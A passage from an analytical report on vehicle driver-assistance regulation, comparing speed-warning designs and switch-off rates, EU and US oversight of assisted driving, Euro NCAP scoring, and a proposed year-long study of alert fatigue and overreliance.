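| Pedal that pushes back | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Vibrating pedal | 0.59 | −0.80 |
| Speed control with vibrating pedal | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Speed control alone | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Drivers considered all five designs useful but disliked the sound and the vibrating pedal. They rated the sound the most annoying, especially when they imagined having a passenger. ETSC therefore wanted to allow only speed control and the pedal that pushes back, although drivers' satisfaction with that pedal was about neutral.

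ETSC also expected drivers to switch the sound off. In TomTom's navigation app AmiGO, where the audible speed warning is off by default, 79% of users turned it on in the first half of 2020, and 30% of those later turned it off. ETSC treats 30% as a conservative estimate for cars, which seems reasonable because the app's users had chosen the warning, unlike drivers of new cars. In a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, the likelihood of switching off an acoustic system was 90%, but people often predict their own behaviour poorly.

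The cascade's benefit depends heavily on how many drivers switch it off. Research that ETSC cites suggests that a light alone could reduce fatal crashes by 5% to 10%, and systems that act on the pedal or engine by 20% to 25%. There is no such figure for the cascade. Suppose that it prevents 20% of fatal crashes among drivers who leave it on and none among the rest. The overall reduction is then 14% if 30% of drivers switch it off, which is better than the light, but only 2% if 90% do, which is worse. Compared with a light that prevents 10% and that everyone keeps on, the cascade is better only if fewer than half of drivers switch it off.

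ETSC was right that no direct evidence supported the cascade. The Commission conceded that there was "no conclusive evidence" about which kind of feedback would be more effective or less annoying, yet it treated all four as equally safe and effective. But the evidence against the cascade is also indirect, because drivers in the Leeds study heard a warning sound on its own, without a light they had first ignored. Oliver Carsten, who led the study, expected the cascade to be less effective because of the delay, but still annoying. The manufacturers' reports could be used to test his prediction.

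The rules also leave manufacturers a lot of freedom over how annoying the sound is. Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* compares cars that meet the same European requirements. The Hyundai Ioniq 6 beeps when the limit changes and beeps loudly several times when the driver exceeds it, and its off switch is in a submenu. BMW and Volkswagen use milder tones, and a Tesla driver can silence the warning with one tap.

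ETSC wanted switching off to take several steps. In the American dealership data, drivers were less likely to turn off lane systems through a menu than with a button, which suggests that extra steps would keep more systems on. But those systems stayed off once turned off, whereas European systems come back on at every start. A European driver who dislikes the beeps would have to go through the menu on every trip, and might do it while driving.

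Automatic slowing would avoid the beeps. InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites* relays a report that the EU is considering satellite-enforced speed limits for cars sold after 2030, though there is no official plan. The Commission calls the work exploratory, according to IamExpat's *EU wants to introduce system that automatically slows speeding cars*. The Leeds ratings suggest that drivers might prefer such a system to a sound. However, it would replace a warning drivers can ignore with a function they may come to rely on. Misread limits would also matter more, because they would change the car's speed instead of just setting off a false warning.

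### Assisted driving in Europe and the United States

In its response to the Commission's review of road safety policy, ETSC (2026) argues that UN Regulation 171 has effectively removed many of the limits on assisted driving. Cars can now overtake without any input from the driver, who remains fully responsible. ETSC expects this to make drivers complacent and slower to react, and it calls for an EU agency to investigate crashes and publish the findings. The case for public investigations is strong even if ETSC is wrong about the regulation. The second-by-second record of the San Antonio crash is public because a US agency investigates such crashes, and the EU has no central equivalent for roads.

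According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's supervised self-driving system, now renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. In April, ETSC warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that approval would bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads. In September, ETSC (2026) objected to two of the system's speed functions and said that one, a speed offset, breaches UN and EU rules.

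American regulators act mostly after cars are on sale. NHTSA investigates crash patterns and can press for a recall, as it did with Autopilot's attention reminders. Insurers add pressure through IIHS's ratings, which manufacturers are free to ignore. ETSC says that US standards don't require several technologies that the EU does, including automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, and that US oversight of automation is weaker. The American approach spares drivers a mandatory beep for speeding, but regulators may learn about overreliance only after people crash.

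### What the ratings reward

Safety ratings can go further than the law because manufacturers compete for stars. Euro NCAP introduced a new testing and rating system in 2026. According to ETSC, Euro NCAP assessed an unusually large number of cars in 2025, just before the change, which suggests that manufacturers plan their launches around its tests. The details of its scoring therefore affect the warnings drivers hear.

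Schwarzer reports that many cars get new map data only every 18 months, and that since 2023 Euro NCAP has given extra points for updates at least every three months. This is a sensible incentive. Euro NCAP's definitions of distraction are harder to judge because they give manufacturers a clear target, but the healthcare workers in Mulhall and colleagues' study met them often enough for about 33 warnings a month.

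Thatcham's road tests score how accurately a car displays the speed limit, but a car that displays it accurately could still have a warning sound that its owner finds intolerable. Testers can rate how harsh the sound is, but testing a new car doesn't show whether its owner will still respond to the warning a year later.

### What no test measures yet

The largest gap in testing is how drivers respond to these systems over months of use. Even Mueller and colleagues' study of Tesla drivers lasted only a month, and regulators and rating programs assess cars when they are new.

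Tests also tend to assess each warning system separately. Each might be tolerable alone, but the driver hears the warnings from all of them. Seaman and colleagues recorded 4 collision warnings per 100 miles, and Mulhall and colleagues counted 1.1 distraction events an hour. At an average of 40 mph, a car with both rates would give nearly 7 warnings per 100 miles, not counting any about speed or lane position.

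Wrong advice from an AI assistant is hard to place in the existing categories. Patel and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 defines misuse as using a system in a way its manufacturer did not intend. But a driver who follows an assistant's advice is using it as intended, so the wrong advice is a performance failure rather than misuse. A test would have to measure how often the assistant is wrong and how often drivers notice.

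It would also need a definition of good advice. Salay and colleagues point out that engineers can't fully specify some tasks, such as recognizing a pedestrian, and have to train the software on examples. They suggest partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. A similar rule could block an instruction to turn where the map shows a ban. Engineers couldn't write a simple rule for deciding whether a rattle is harmless, so tests with drivers would still be necessary.

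### A study of both hazards

A single study could measure alert fatigue and overreliance in the same drivers. Researchers would recruit buyers of one new car model and randomly give each an early or a late collision-warning setting, both already on sale. Random assignment would avoid the bias that arises when different kinds of people buy different systems. For a year, the cars would record warnings, braking, where drivers looked and when they switched systems off.

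Each driver would also visit a test track once, after a week, six months or a year. The researchers would stage three events there in random order: a hazard with a warning, a hazard that the system misses, and a spoken instruction to make a turn that a sign forbids. Each driver would visit only once because experiencing a staged miss would make them more careful the next time.

| What it measures | On the road | On the track |
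|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Systems switched off, slower braking after true warnings | Response to the hazard with a warning |
| Overreliance on silence | Fewer glances at the road and mirrors | Response to the hazard without a warning |
| Overreliance on advice | Not tested, for safety | Share of drivers who make the forbidden turn |

The study would need about 800 drivers. In Victor and colleagues' test, 28% of drivers hit the unannounced hazard. If one setting produced that rate and the other halved it, each group would need about 130 drivers for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing two settings at three points in time would take six groups. At 10,000 miles each, the drivers would cover 8 million miles and, if the Michigan rate still holds, get about 2,300 warnings of a possible impending crash, enough to see whether braking slows over the year.

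The late setting should produce fewer needless warnings, so more drivers might leave it on and respond to it. They might also check the road less when the system is silent. The study would measure both effects, which a manufacturer needs to know before choosing a threshold. Its main weakness is that people who agree to a year of recording may drive more carefully than those who refuse.
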